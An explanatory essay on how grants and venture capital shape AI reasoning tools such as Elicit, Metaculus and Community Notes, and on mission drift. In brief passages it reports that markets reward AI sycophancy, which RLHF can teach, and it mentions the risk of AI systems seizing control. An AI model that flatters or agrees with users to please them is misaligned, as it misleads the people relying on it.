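# Nonprofit and venture funding for AI reasoning tools, and the risk of mission drift

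## What reasoning tools are for, and who can pay for them

An epistemic tool is software for reaching true beliefs and good decisions. The term covers programs that collect and weigh scientific evidence, forecasting sites, systems that help a group settle a disagreement, and services that add context to claims as people read them. Many now run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The organisations that build these tools get their money from grants, investors, sales or some mix of these, and the mix affects what they build and for whom. The risk is mission drift, a lasting shift in whom an organisation serves or what it optimises, away from its stated purpose and toward what its funders or customers reward.

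Elicit, a company whose software searches and summarises research papers, defines good reasoning in *Elicit's Mission Is to Scale Up Good Reasoning* as whatever reliably leads to true beliefs and good decisions. Some people already reason this way. Cochrane, an international network of medical researchers, pools the results of clinical studies in systematic reviews. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, start from how often similar events have happened and then adjust for the case at hand. Elicit considers such work rare and expects AI to make it very cheap.

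### Three examples

Elicit's product is an example of evidence synthesis. In Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, the text of an October 2025 talk, chief executive Andreas Stuhlmüller described a version then in development. A user types a question and answers a few more about which sources and outcomes matter. The software then plans a search, extracts the relevant data and puts them in a table, where the user can click any entry to see the quotation behind it.

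Public forecasts are a second kind of tool. On Metaculus, a site that opened in 2016, members of the public put probabilities on questions about the future. The site publishes a combined forecast for each question and records the accuracy of each forecaster and of the crowd as a whole. In September 2022, Metaculus (2022) counted more than a million predictions on over 6,000 questions.

Community Notes adds context notes beneath posts on X (formerly Twitter). Contributors propose notes and rate each other's, and an open-source algorithm publishes a note only when people who normally disagree both rate it as helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to submit AI-written notes, but contributors' ratings still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single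 AI writer produced 52 percent of the notes that reached readers in June 2026. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which released that writer, so the figure is the operator's own.

Stuhlmüller sorts projects like these by whether they raise the ceiling, which means reasoning better than any person does now, or raise the floor, which means making everyone in society better at it. He puts Community Notes in the floor group, and Elicit and software for modelling scenarios in the ceiling group. Scenario software could weigh the evidence on far more factors than a human analyst has time for. Some projects attempt both, and public forecasts seem to be one of them, since a ministry could plan with them and anyone can read them. Raising the floor this way has proved hard. Sylvain Chevalier of Metaculus concedes that newcomers do not know what to do with a 75 percent forecast.

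The distinction affects funding because a ceiling tool can do much of its good through a small number of users who face difficult decisions and often have budgets, while a floor tool has to reach people who had not looked for one.

### Excludable goods and public goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a grain of rice, and excludable if its supplier can stop people who don't pay from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the usual definition of a public good, which is a good that is neither rivalrous nor excludable, with national defence as the standard example. A film in a cinema is non-rivalrous but excludable, so economists call it a club good or, in CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, an excludable public good.

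Markets tend to undersupply public goods, as an example from the encyclopedia shows. Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to build. If they split the cost, each gains 25. But either can listen even if only the other pays, so Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. If she pays, he gains 100 instead of 25, and if she doesn't, he gains nothing instead of losing 50. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the station isn't built. Scrambling the signal would solve this free-rider problem, because neither could then listen without paying. But a provider that can exclude people may choose not to. CORE Econ, for example, could charge for its economics textbook but gives the ebook away.

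Software behind a login is excludable, so its builder can nearly always charge for access, but not always for what the software produces. (An AI tool is also somewhat rivalrous, because every query uses computing time.) In the encyclopedia's example, anyone can own a particular steam engine, but the idea of a steam engine is a public good. A subscription to Elicit is like the engine, and a published finding that a treatment does not work is like the idea.

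| Tool | Beneficiaries a builder could charge | Beneficiaries a builder could not charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence synthesis | Researchers, drug companies and agencies that need an answer from the literature | Patients, readers of the published result, later researchers who build on it |
| Public forecasts | Organisations that commission questions or buy private answers | Anyone who sees the published probability, and everyone whom a better decision helps |
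| Context notes | The platform and, in principle, its subscribers | People whom a false post never reaches because others stopped sharing it |

Evidence synthesis is the easiest of these to sell. A drug company gains from a fast, accurate answer and can keep it to itself. Stuhlmüller says most Elicit users ask questions in biomedicine or pharma, such as the burden of disease from antimicrobial resistance.

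People disagree about whether forecasting needs subsidies. In prediction markets, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) argues that few of these markets exist because a large market needs people who trade for reasons other than superior knowledge, and prediction markets attract few of them. Savers stay away because each winner's gain is somebody's loss, and fees make the total negative. Gamblers want quick results. In late March 2024 they had £227,421 on a minor tennis match in progress and £5,190 on the next winner of Wimbledon. That leaves experts trading against experts, each with reason to suspect the other's offer. The essay concludes that markets on most important questions will not work without subsidies, and that cheaper ways of pooling information are usually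 more attractive. Its figures are from 2024, but its argument about dull, slow questions does not depend on them.

The economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing advocate of prediction markets, rejects the complaint. *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch* argues that people who want a forecast can pay for it, and that a market has not failed just because it doesn't give them one for free. That seems right when one party has most of the interest in the answer, such as a firm that wants to know whether its product will be ready on time. It helps less when the value is spread thinly over millions of people, because they are then in Bob and Sally's position. For such cases, *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, says there is no reason why a government or foundation should not support a market from outside.

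Free riding may not be the main reason for weak sales. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden guesses that forecasting practices are useful, but not useful enough for outsiders who adopt them to beat experienced professionals, and that professions change their habits slowly. If he is right, a forecasting organisation could struggle to sell even to clients who would keep the whole benefit. A lack of customers is therefore weak evidence that a tool supplies a public good, because potential customers may not think the tool is worth much.

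Context notes are the hardest to charge readers for. X could show them only to subscribers, but much of a note's benefit comes from stopping other people from reposting, and those who never see the post as a result don't know they have benefited. The University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* summarises an analysis of 237,180 repost cascades, in which notes cut subsequent spread by 61.2 percent on average, although they often arrived after the most viral stage.

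That leaves the platform as the likely payer. In May 2025 Weibo, a Chinese social network, began paying 5 to 50 yuan for eligible approved notes, and it can also redirect advertising revenue from a misleading post to the people who corrected it. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used data from the 90 days before the policy to project what would have happened without it, then compared the projection with the next 90 days. The numbers of contributors and notes rose sharply. Note quality, as scored by a language model, stayed in line with the projection. Evidence that the number of displayed notes grew more than projected was inconclusive, and engagement per note fell below the projection. A before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes, but the results suggest that the payments led to more notes, while the benefit to readers also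 depended on review and display, which the payments did not affect.

### What donors want and what customers buy

Customers pay for the benefits they receive themselves, while donors often care most about the benefits to everyone else. Finnveden works on AI and epistemics because he thinks most of the risk of human extinction, or of AI systems seizing control, comes from "unforced errors", mistakes that few powerful people would make if they understood the danger. Everyone benefits when a catastrophe is avoided, but nobody can charge them for that benefit.

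He also advises against building what industry already has strong incentives to build. His example of an insufficiently ambitious project is a tool that automatically finds and combines randomised trials of medical interventions. A drug company might happily pay for such a tool. The central problem in funding epistemic tools is that the benefits that motivate donors are often ones no customer pays for.

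The two kinds of benefit can arrive together. The encyclopedia illustrates a positive externality, a good effect on people outside a transaction, with a beekeeper who sells honey and whose bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard for free. Similarly, a company that sells literature reviews to drug firms may improve the care of patients who have never heard of it. But the beekeeper puts the hives where the honey is best, and honey sales give no reason to move them if the orchard needs them elsewhere.

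Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from April 2026, expects a builder's incentives to shape thousands of small design decisions, as well as choices about access, pricing and what to optimise. It recommends that organisations whose incentives match the public good develop the tools, but acknowledges that few of them may have enough money. As a fallback, it suggests that poorer organisations with better incentives publish evaluations of the tools that richer ones build.

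### Three legal forms

When a customer's wishes conflict with the original purpose, the organization's legal form largely determines who decides between them. The table shows the usual arrangement in the United States.

| | Nonprofit | Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Conventional venture-backed company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns it | Nobody | Shareholders | Shareholders: typically founders, staff and investment funds |
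| Who can remove its leaders | The board, which in many nonprofits also chooses its own successors | The board removes executives; shareholders elect the board | The same, but investors often hold contractual rights to board seats |
| How it raises money | Donations, grants, fees and loans; it cannot sell equity | Sales, loans and the sale of shares | Mainly the sale of shares in successive rounds, then sales |
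| What happens to a surplus | It stays in the organisation, for the stated purpose | Directors may reinvest it or pay it to shareholders | Directors usually reinvest it in growth; investors expect their return when the company is sold or lists its shares |

Venture capital is money that funds invest in young companies in exchange for equity, expecting a few very large successes to pay for the many failures. A public benefit corporation (PBC) can take venture capital too, but its charter names a public benefit that directors must balance against shareholders' interests. Metaculus became a PBC in 2022. Its charter commits it to fostering the forecasting community, informing people who serve the public good, and widening public access to forecasts, and it promised to report on these goals every year. An organisation's work can also move from one form to another. Stuhlmüller co-founded the nonprofit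 Ought and later Elicit, which has since raised venture capital.

*The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) identifies two difficulties for organisations that pursue a social mission by commercial means. They have to account for both their social and their commercial performance, and they have to answer to several parties who may want different things.

### How to recognise mission drift

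Definitions of drift vary in breadth. RSM, the business school of Erasmus University Rotterdam, describes it as divergence from an original mission statement, which would take in changes that have nothing to do with money. *Mission Drift What Leads and How to Avoid* concentrates on the danger that financial aims come before social ones, and that fits a charity chasing grants less well than a company chasing sales. Defining drift as a lasting shift toward whatever the funding rewards covers both. Four questions help to detect it:

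1. Who are the users? Prices and customer lists are better evidence here than the home page.
2. What do the builders optimise the product for? They might track the accuracy of its answers, the hours it saves, or how many customers renew.
3. Which work gets the staff and the budget?
4. What does the organisation give up when money and mission conflict?

The question about conflict is the most informative, because the answers to the other three can have innocent explanations. For example, a company may court rich customers for two years to pay for a free public version. The question about conflict is also the hardest for outsiders to answer, since few organisations publish the offers they turned down.

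A broad mission makes all four harder to apply. Elicit's statement of purpose lists companies and investors, as well as governments, courts and researchers, among those who should reason better, so serving a corporate customer does not in itself depart from the mission. Judging drift requires checking whether the other groups on that list still get anything.

A change of method is not mission drift if it serves the same people and the same end. When Community Notes let AI systems write notes, it changed who drafts them, but the readers and the standard for publication stayed the same. It would be drift if X began to choose notes for the advertising revenue they bring in. Nonprofits can also drift, even if they sell nothing. A forecasting charity has drifted if it set out to inform local officials but now writes most of its questions on the one subject its largest donor cares about.

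## What grant funding rewards

Foundations that fund reasoning tools rarely use them, so they have to rely on indirect evidence to judge whether the tools help anyone. Builders who depend on grants have to supply that evidence.

### From proposal to renewal

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a large American grantmaker that gets much of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, staff find most grantees themselves and only occasionally invite open applications. An investigator talks to a candidate and, if senior colleagues like the idea, typically spends one to three months looking into it, or four to six if the grant is complex. The candidate spends around 20 hours answering questions about the plan, the budget and what could go wrong. Senior staff then decide, often within two weeks, after reading and discussing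 the investigator's written case, and may approve a grant for software they have never used. After formal approval, American nonprofits waited a median of 22 days for the money in 2024.

In February 2026, Coefficient Giving closed a call for projects on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. Its *Request for Proposals* described plans to spend $8–10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting six months to two years. Applicants could expect a first reply in six to eight weeks, and rejections usually came without feedback. Reviewers considered how likely a project was to succeed and how much it could improve high-stakes decisions, and for-profit companies had to meet a higher standard.

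Coefficient considered users at two points in its criteria. A team could cite an earlier product with a large user base as one of several signs of competence. It could also show that senior decision-makers wanted the proposed tool, but Coefficient said that neither this nor a focus on global catastrophic risks was required.

Funders have good reason not to rely too heavily on users' opinions. Coefficient's call predicts that the market will keep encouraging sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter people and agree with them, because mild flattery makes users more satisfied. A funder who went by satisfaction scores would fund more of it. Funders can judge a forecasting tool by its accuracy instead, since events eventually settle each question. A tool that analyses arguments has no such score, so its evaluation depends more on the investigator's impression.

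After making a grant, Coefficient Giving doesn't require written reports by default. For most grants, the investigator gets in touch about every six months to ask about progress and problems. Renewal requires another investigation. Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* describes the process for one of its funds. Grants there normally last two years, and the renewal inquiry should start at least three months before the grant ends. The grantee sends a budget, a list of its main accomplishments with evidence of progress toward the agreed goals, and new goals for the next two years. If the fund decides not to renew, it often pays for one more year so that the grantee can adjust.

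A builder could include user numbers in that list of accomplishments, and an investigator could phone some users, but neither procedure specifies a role for users. If researchers stop using a subsidised literature tool in March, its grant can run until the following year, whereas a company with monthly subscribers would see subscriptions fall in April.

### Work that reads well to a grantmaker

*What I didn't expect about being a funder* (2026), by a grantmaker named James, describes the weakness from the funder's side. A nonprofit that doesn't meet a need can carry on for as long as it tells donors a compelling story, whereas a company would eventually run out of money. James says nonprofits don't often tell their funders bad news, so he tends to hear it from other people. He cuts almost every nonprofit's goals by at least half before he considers what they would be worth. He quotes Kevin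 Starr of the Mulago Foundation as saying that funders never lose their jobs for failing to create enough change.

Other funders see the same pressure. *Lightcone Commons*, the 2026 announcement of a platform for philanthropic funding, warns that applicants have an incentive to pitch aggressively, which can make evaluation adversarial. Longview, which advises large donors and runs its own funds, requires grantees of its Emerging Challenges Fund to have a public case for their impact that appeals to a wide range of donors. This condition is sensible for a fund with more than 2,000 donors, but it favours projects whose benefits are easy to explain, and those of an epistemic tool can be hard to explain. If a tool helps 10,000 people each make slightly better decisions, most of them won't notice, and an applicant will probably find it easier to write about one meeting with a minister.

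Grantmakers' priorities can affect what applicants build as well as how they describe it. Coefficient expected only a minority of the projects in its call to deal directly with global catastrophic risks, but it still intended to favour applicants who had worked on those risks. An applicant with a general-purpose tool therefore had a reason to present it as a tool for AI policy. If the applicant built the features AI policy researchers wanted and neglected other users, Coefficient's priorities would have changed whom the tool served.

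Hiding bad news may be a poor strategy even for a nonprofit that only wants money. James trusts grantees more when they admit problems, and says that leaders who close ineffective projects nearly always gain standing with funders. The founders of the Maternal Health Initiative shut it down after concluding that its programme had brought little benefit, though they noted that they had only three employees to let go. James heard an overwhelmingly positive response to the closure, but he says such decisions are extremely rare.

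### Waiting for another funder

Many foundations refuse to be the first to support a new project. Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* (2020) argues that this stifles innovation. To get funding, a new organisation needs a track record, which it can't build without money.

Waiting can be rational for each donor. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes two donors who have the same favourite charity but different second choices. Each would like the other to fund the favourite, leaving their own money free for their second choice. If both wait for the other to do so, the favourite gets nothing. The radio listeners Bob and Sally faced the same problem.

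Austin, who works at Manifund, a nonprofit platform for donations to charitable projects, says that when he was raising money for two of Manifund's ventures, each funder would ask why the other wasn't paying, and weeks or months would go by.

Funders have tried several remedies. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for wealthy donors, offers pledges that match outside donations at a set rate, such as two to one. This gives outside donors a reason to give, because their gifts bring in more money.

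Lightcone Commons instead has funders list their preferences and split the cost of each project in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a funder with $3 million will support a project up to $100,000, and a funder with $1 million will go up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, and the smaller funder covers the last $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000. The rule works once both have said they want the project. A funder could still rank it low and hope that others pay, although they can revise their plans before the round ends. The organisers expected to distribute $15–25 million in the first round and to announce recommendations by October 22, 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

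These schemes have more people judging applications than funding them. Two of the biggest funders in the Lightcone round are Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Twelve people took part in a 2024 round of recommendations for a single funder, Tallinn, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). An applicant whom one recommender dislikes can still win support from another, but none of the twelve could help if Tallinn lost interest in the subject.

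Coefficient Giving's call for reasoning tools is an example of that danger. Applications closed on February 7, 2026. On February 25, Coefficient told applicants that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to pay for fewer projects than it had announced. The fund has been inactive since March 30, though Coefficient still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds. Marcus, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who welcomed the closure, did not expect Coefficient's forecasting grants to fall below $5 million in 2026 or 2027. But a forecasting project now has to compete under the criteria of a fund with a different main purpose. A team that applied in January could have lost its chance of a grant even though neither its tool nor users' opinion of it had changed.

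### Manifund's case against the default

Manifund's staff think many founders choose the nonprofit form out of habit. Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* (2026) advises people starting AI safety projects to ask who benefits from the work and whether any of them can pay. If someone can, it advises founders to consider taking the money and to rely on donations only for things no one can pay for.

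The essay argues that organisations drift toward whatever their funding rewards, and that revenue is often a better guide than donations. Donors respond every three to twelve months and have to reason about what other people will need, while customers know what they want and respond within days or even seconds. A company can also sell equity and reinvest its revenue, so its growth can compound, while a charity has to keep persuading grantmakers. The authors expect AI safety funding to grow a hundredfold and doubt that the number of trusted grantmakers can grow with it.

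They don't treat profit as proof of value, since a company can make money from addictive products or at the expense of outsiders. They also think some work fits the nonprofit form better, including research for publication, help for those who can't pay, public advocacy and scrutiny of AI companies. But their test asks only whether *any* beneficiary can pay. A tool that helps drug companies and voters passes because of the drug companies, whose payments say nothing about whether it helps the voters. (Manifund's staff also run Surplus, an incubator for for-profit companies, so they have an interest in the answer.)

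Manifund is itself a nonprofit, and it covers most of its costs with its own earnings. It charges a 5 percent fee on donations made through its platform, so a $100,000 donation brings in $5,000. The authors prefer the fee to having a grantmaker estimate Manifund's value, because Manifund will close if people stop finding it useful. The fee gives quick evidence of whether donors want the service, but weaker evidence about the projects they support, because Manifund earns as much from a gift to a useless project as from an equal gift to an excellent one.

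A Longview staff member, giving a personal view, replied at length to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Carol, its primary author, had posted it. The staff member agreed that founders should consider becoming companies, but thought the essay neglected the drawbacks and drew the wrong lesson from the coming money. If philanthropic funding is about to become abundant, the staff member argued, grantmaking could become much faster and larger. This may then be the easiest time in history to found an ambitious nonprofit, so it would be odd for founders to respond by seeking a different kind of capital.

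Austin answered that money alone wouldn't fix the system. Equity rewards successful founders and lets them fund the next generation, while the head of a successful charity has to hope that grantmakers recognise its success. He wanted new organisations to incorporate as companies by default and large foundations to reward good results with prizes and retrospective grants. The staff member agreed that companies reward extreme success far better, but doubted that a chief executive's pay measures their contribution. Company boards have stronger reasons than grantmakers to disregard social impact. If money were plentiful, charities could also pay more, and funders short of good projects would have less reason to argue over who pays.

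The main disagreement is about what limits grantmaking now. Carol suspected that large funders hold back because they fear harmful or low-quality projects. If so, more money would do little to speed up grantmaking. The staff member called this a reasonable worry.

A narrower objection is that more money for philanthropy as a whole doesn't guarantee more for reasoning tools, which is what a founder has to care about. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its total giving rose by more than 50 percent in 2025, and that it more than doubled the funding it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, to over $200 million. Yet Coefficient announced the end of the Forecasting Fund the following February.

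### The tax arithmetic

American donors can deduct gifts to charity from their taxable income. A donor who pays 37 percent tax on each additional dollar can give a charity a full dollar of earnings or, after tax, put 63 cents into a company. The charity gets about 59 percent more (1/0.63 − 1).

Manifund compares the tax benefit with a 10 percent chance of growing tenfold as a company. If the company otherwise stays the same size, its expected size is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, a gain of 90 percent. Manifund calls this "way more" than the tax benefit. That description is generous, because 1.9 is only about a fifth more than the tax benefit's multiple of 1.59, and the tax benefit would be larger if the chance of growing tenfold were below about 6.5 percent.

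The result also depends on the donor. The 37 percent rate is the top federal income tax rate. At a 24 percent rate, the deduction lets a donor give only 32 percent more for the same after-tax cost. It adds nothing to money already held by foundations, which make many of the grants for epistemic tools.

The comparison assumes that only a company has a 10 percent chance of growing tenfold. If the nonprofit already had that chance, and becoming a company raised it to 20 percent, expected size would rise from 1.9 to 2.8, a gain of 47 percent, which is less than the tax benefit.

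The essay also assumes that impact grows in proportion to size. A company that grows by serving richer customers may do less good per dollar than it did when it was small. By the essay's numbers, the charity does more good if the larger company's good per dollar falls below about 69 percent of its earlier level. Investors can make such a drop more likely, which the essay partly acknowledges when it warns that they may not see revenue as merely a proxy for doing good.

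### QURI, Meta and EleutherAI

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) built open-source tools for people who need to estimate things they can't measure. Guesstimate works like a spreadsheet whose cells hold ranges instead of single numbers, and Squiggle is a small programming language for the same purpose. The founder started QURI in 2019, mainly to help researchers in the effective altruism and rationality communities. According to *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, the founder's 2026 announcement, QURI's funders included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Foresight Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund, as well as some independent donors.

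QURI had several funders, but its funding was not secure. It raised money year by year, mostly asking for much less than $1 million. Most funders in effective altruism had shifted their focus to other areas, such as technical AI safety. The FTX Future Fund and later Coefficient's Forecasting Fund took an interest in QURI's field, but both closed fairly quickly. In 2026 QURI's founder left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, and QURI now has no full-time employees. It has enough committed money to keep its main tools running for at least four years.

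QURI closed because its founder judged the new job more valuable, not because it lacked grants. The founder was also worried about how soon powerful AI might arrive and about the cost of computing. Asked why Guesstimate and Squiggle had not become a business, the founder replied that the market was small, that reaching a larger one would probably have meant changing the product, and that focusing on sales would have hurt the researchers QURI wanted to help. Grants let QURI keep serving those researchers but did not make it large, and perhaps it could not have become large without changing whom it served.

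Meta, a search engine unrelated to Facebook's later name, used AI to help scientists find and prioritise papers. In 2017 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, announced that it had agreed to buy the company, which had previously charged a subscription. In the announcement, *CZI to Boost Scientific Research with AI-powered Meta*, the initiative noted that researchers in biomedicine alone published more than 4,000 papers a day. According to ITBusiness.ca, Meta no longer intended to profit from the search engine after the purchase and would concentrate on getting information to whoever needed it most.

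Free access probably widened the group that could use Meta, which is what a donor should want. It also meant Meta had no subscribers whose renewals might have paid for the service if its owner changed plans. The Initiative later added a note to its announcement saying it would shut down the application on March 31, 2022, a little over five years after agreeing to buy it. Subscriptions might not have kept Meta open, since a small company can run out of customers. But because Meta was free and had one philanthropic owner, that owner could close it no matter how much its users valued it.

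EleutherAI is a research laboratory and doesn't make reasoning tools, but its leaders faced an unusually clear choice between nonprofit and venture funding. It began as a group of volunteers who built open alternatives to OpenAI's models, and became a nonprofit in early 2023. Volunteers had found that they couldn't sustain advanced research alongside a full-time job, and The NonProfit Times reported that the new institute would let more than 20 of them work on it full time.

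The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that a prominent venture capitalist promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI if it gave up its charitable status. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, declined. The organisation's annual budget was under $3 million, and companies such as OpenAI and Google had hired away some of its staff at three or four times their pay. The article does not name the investor, who might not have raised the full amount. Still, Biderman disclosed an offer that the organisation turned down, and outsiders seldom get this kind of evidence about drift.

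Money still affected EleutherAI's work after it refused the offer. It stopped trying to build the largest open models because, according to Biderman, others with far bigger budgets were doing so. EleutherAI says it broadened its work from releasing models to studying them as public access to models improved. Both explanations can be true, and the new work still serves its original aim of letting independent researchers examine AI systems. Its supporters have included Open Philanthropy, Omidyar Network and two AI companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI. When Biderman approaches large foundations, they ask how they can know that EleutherAI won't follow OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and then created a for-profit arm to raise more money.

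## What venture funding rewards

A venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, and the investors would have wanted several times that amount back. Venture funds depend on a few very large successes, so a company that takes their money has to grow far beyond what would cover its own costs. For a company building an epistemic tool, this changes which customers are worth having.

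### Why a fund needs a few very large exits

A venture fund usually lasts about ten years. Its managers collect their share of the profit only when they return cash to the fund's investors, so they depend on exits, which means selling a company or listing its shares on a stock exchange. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. On average, respondents reported that 15 percent of their exits were listings, 53 percent were sales and 32 percent were failures, and several admitted that many of the sales were disguised failures. Only 9 percent of exits returned more than ten times the money invested.

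A hypothetical fund puts $1 into each of ten companies. Three lose everything, two return $1.50 each, three return $3 each and one returns $7, for a total of $19 from nine companies. The firms in the survey advertised an average return of 3.5 times to their own investors. This fund would need $35 to match that, so the tenth company would have to return $16. If it returned $3, the fund would make only 2.2 times its money.

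Managers can't tell in advance which company will be the tenth, so they look for companies that could be. Respondents who set a minimum multiple required 5.5 times their money on average, and those who specialised in young companies required 7.5 times.

### A worked example

Suppose investors put $22 million into a company that makes a research tool, and hope to get back ten times as much. The assumptions in the table are illustrative.

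| Step | Illustrative assumption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First investment | $22 million, in a company worth $100 million after the round | Investors hold 22% |
| Later rounds | New investors buy 20% of the company, then others buy 25% | 22% × 0.80 × 0.75 = 13.2% |
| Return wanted | Ten times the investment | $220 million |
| Value at exit | Investors still hold 13.2% | $220 million ÷ 0.132 = about $1.67 billion |
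| Yearly revenue | A buyer pays ten times revenue | About $167 million |
| If individuals pay | $12 a month, or $144 a year | About 1.16 million subscribers |
| If organisations pay | $200,000 a year each | About 830 contracts |

Dilution does much of the work here. If the investors had kept their 22 percent, an exit at $1 billion would have been enough.

The 22 percent stake is close to the 23 percent that survey respondents aimed for on average. A tenfold return is demanding but consistent with their average required return of 31 percent a year, which multiplies money by ten in about eight and a half years. Specialists in mature companies wanted only 3.2 times their money, but even that multiple requires a $533 million exit, for which the company would need about 370,000 subscribers or 267 contracts. If a buyer also paid twenty times revenue instead of ten, the company would need about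 185,000 subscribers.

A tool with 5,000 subscribers at $12 a month would earn $720,000 a year. That might support a small nonprofit team like the one at QURI, which mostly asked its funders for much less than $1 million at a time. But at ten times revenue, a company with the same tool would be worth $7.2 million, less than a third of what the investors put in, so it could be a failed investment even though the tool was just as useful to its subscribers.

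### How the target reaches the company

The pressure starts with the share price. In the survey, 86 percent of respondents said the anticipated exit was important in setting a valuation, and 46 percent called it the most important factor. A founder who accepts a high valuation therefore also accepts a high forecast for the exit. The company then has to justify a higher price in the next round. If the price falls, many contracts give earlier investors extra shares, which reduces the percentage of the company that founders and staff own.

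Investors usually also have a liquidation preference, a right to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. If the later rounds in the example raised $50 million and $150 million, investors would have put in $222 million, including the first $22 million. If each round carried a simple preference, a sale at $222 million would leave nothing for founders and employees, even though that price is more than twice the company's value after the first round. Even people who care about the mission would then find it hard to accept a modest sale to a buyer who would look after the public version of the tool.

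Board seats give investors a say in decisions made between funding rounds. The typical investor surveyed by Gompers and colleagues sat on five boards and spent 18 hours a week with the companies. Respondents gave strategic advice to 87 percent of their companies on average, helped 72 percent find further investors, and introduced 69 percent to customers. Customer introductions help a company, but they also steer it toward institutional buyers, because a board member can introduce a founder to the head of research at a drug company but not to 100,000 students.

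None of this means that investors hand over a sales target on the first day. Among specialists in young companies, 31 percent did not forecast cash flows at all and 48 percent said they often invested on gut feeling. They cared most about the team. Specialists in mature companies cared more about the business, and only 7 percent of them did without forecasts. A founder may thus have a few years in which nobody objects to a free product, and generosity in those years is poor evidence about what the company will do later. (The answers are self-reported and predate the current AI boom, so the percentages may have changed.)

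### From a public tool to an enterprise product

At the prices in the example, one contract brings in about as much revenue as 1,390 subscribers. If one free user in twenty subscribed, a company would need about 23 million users to reach 1.16 million subscribers, which is a lot for software used to read scientific papers. The 830 contracts seem more attainable, and a company can pursue them one at a time.

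Three markets offer such contracts. Enterprise search helps employees find things in their employer's documents, which is a problem in most large organisations. Productivity software sells by the seat, and a buyer can estimate its value by multiplying the hours it saves by employees' hourly cost. Companies in regulated industries such as pharmaceuticals have to document how they reached a conclusion, so they will pay for a tool that records its sources.

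Each of these markets could use a good evidence tool. But the buyers would also ask for access controls, connections to private databases, and audit records, and building these would take engineers' time away from work such as a public page on the state of the evidence for a treatment. The findings may also stay private.

A venture-funded company can keep a free version of its tool as a reasonable marketing expense, since students who learn to use it may later persuade their employers to buy the full product. But this gives the company much more reason to serve likely customers than, say, a local official in a poor country. Mission drift would show up in who gets new features and how tight the free limits become, well before the company closed the free version.

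### The case for taking the money

*AI safety needs startups*, an essay from BlueDot, which runs courses and an incubator for people entering AI safety, calls revenue a reality check. Sales show that people want a product, while a lack of sales may mean that they don't know about it, don't think it worth the price, or don't want it. The essay argues, much as the grantmaker James did, that without this test a project can survive for years on a persuasive story.

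Companies can also raise money more easily than nonprofits. BlueDot cites an estimate of about $190 billion for venture investment in AI in 2025. One start-up, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. A company can also offer equity to engineers who would otherwise join a frontier laboratory.

BlueDot adds that a company with a strong business case can go to another investor if one loses interest, whereas a nonprofit may have only a handful of possible funders. Applicants to Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund probably faced this problem when the fund was discontinued. Venture investors disagree about which companies will become huge, but nearly all of them need companies that do, so a founder who switches investors still needs a large exit. The $190 billion is therefore a poor guide to how much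 funding is available for a public forecasting site.

### Alignment taxes and windfalls

Elicit has a more specific argument for building epistemic tools as a business. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. An alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance a developer accepts to build an aligned system instead of a merely useful one. Elicit provisionally defines it as an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful future AI but reduce the company's profits over the next 3 to 12 months. An alignment windfall is an investment that the company expects to help with alignment and raise profits over the same period.

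One of Elicit's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. The researcher Jan Leike estimated that it accounted for 5 to 20 percent of the cost of an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. Elicit considers it easily worth the cost because it made models both safer and more valuable. The example is also awkward for a maker of reasoning tools, because the same training can teach a model sycophancy, which may also sell.

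Elicit's main example is its own method, factored cognition. The software splits a hard question into small tasks, such as finding studies, screening them and extracting a result, then combines the answers, and people can check each step. Elicit modelled the steps on systematic reviews. It says its users need this transparency because they stake their reputations on the claims they make, and it therefore sees making the product trustworthy and making it valuable as the same work.

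Another part of the argument is that a company can influence its competitors. Start-ups choose among the designs they know about and tend to follow whatever looks promising for the next month or two. If one company proves that a safer design can sell, its competitors have a selfish reason to copy it. This would be a benefit even if most of the company's customers were drug firms. Grants alone couldn't produce it, because a subsidised tool doesn't show that the design is profitable.

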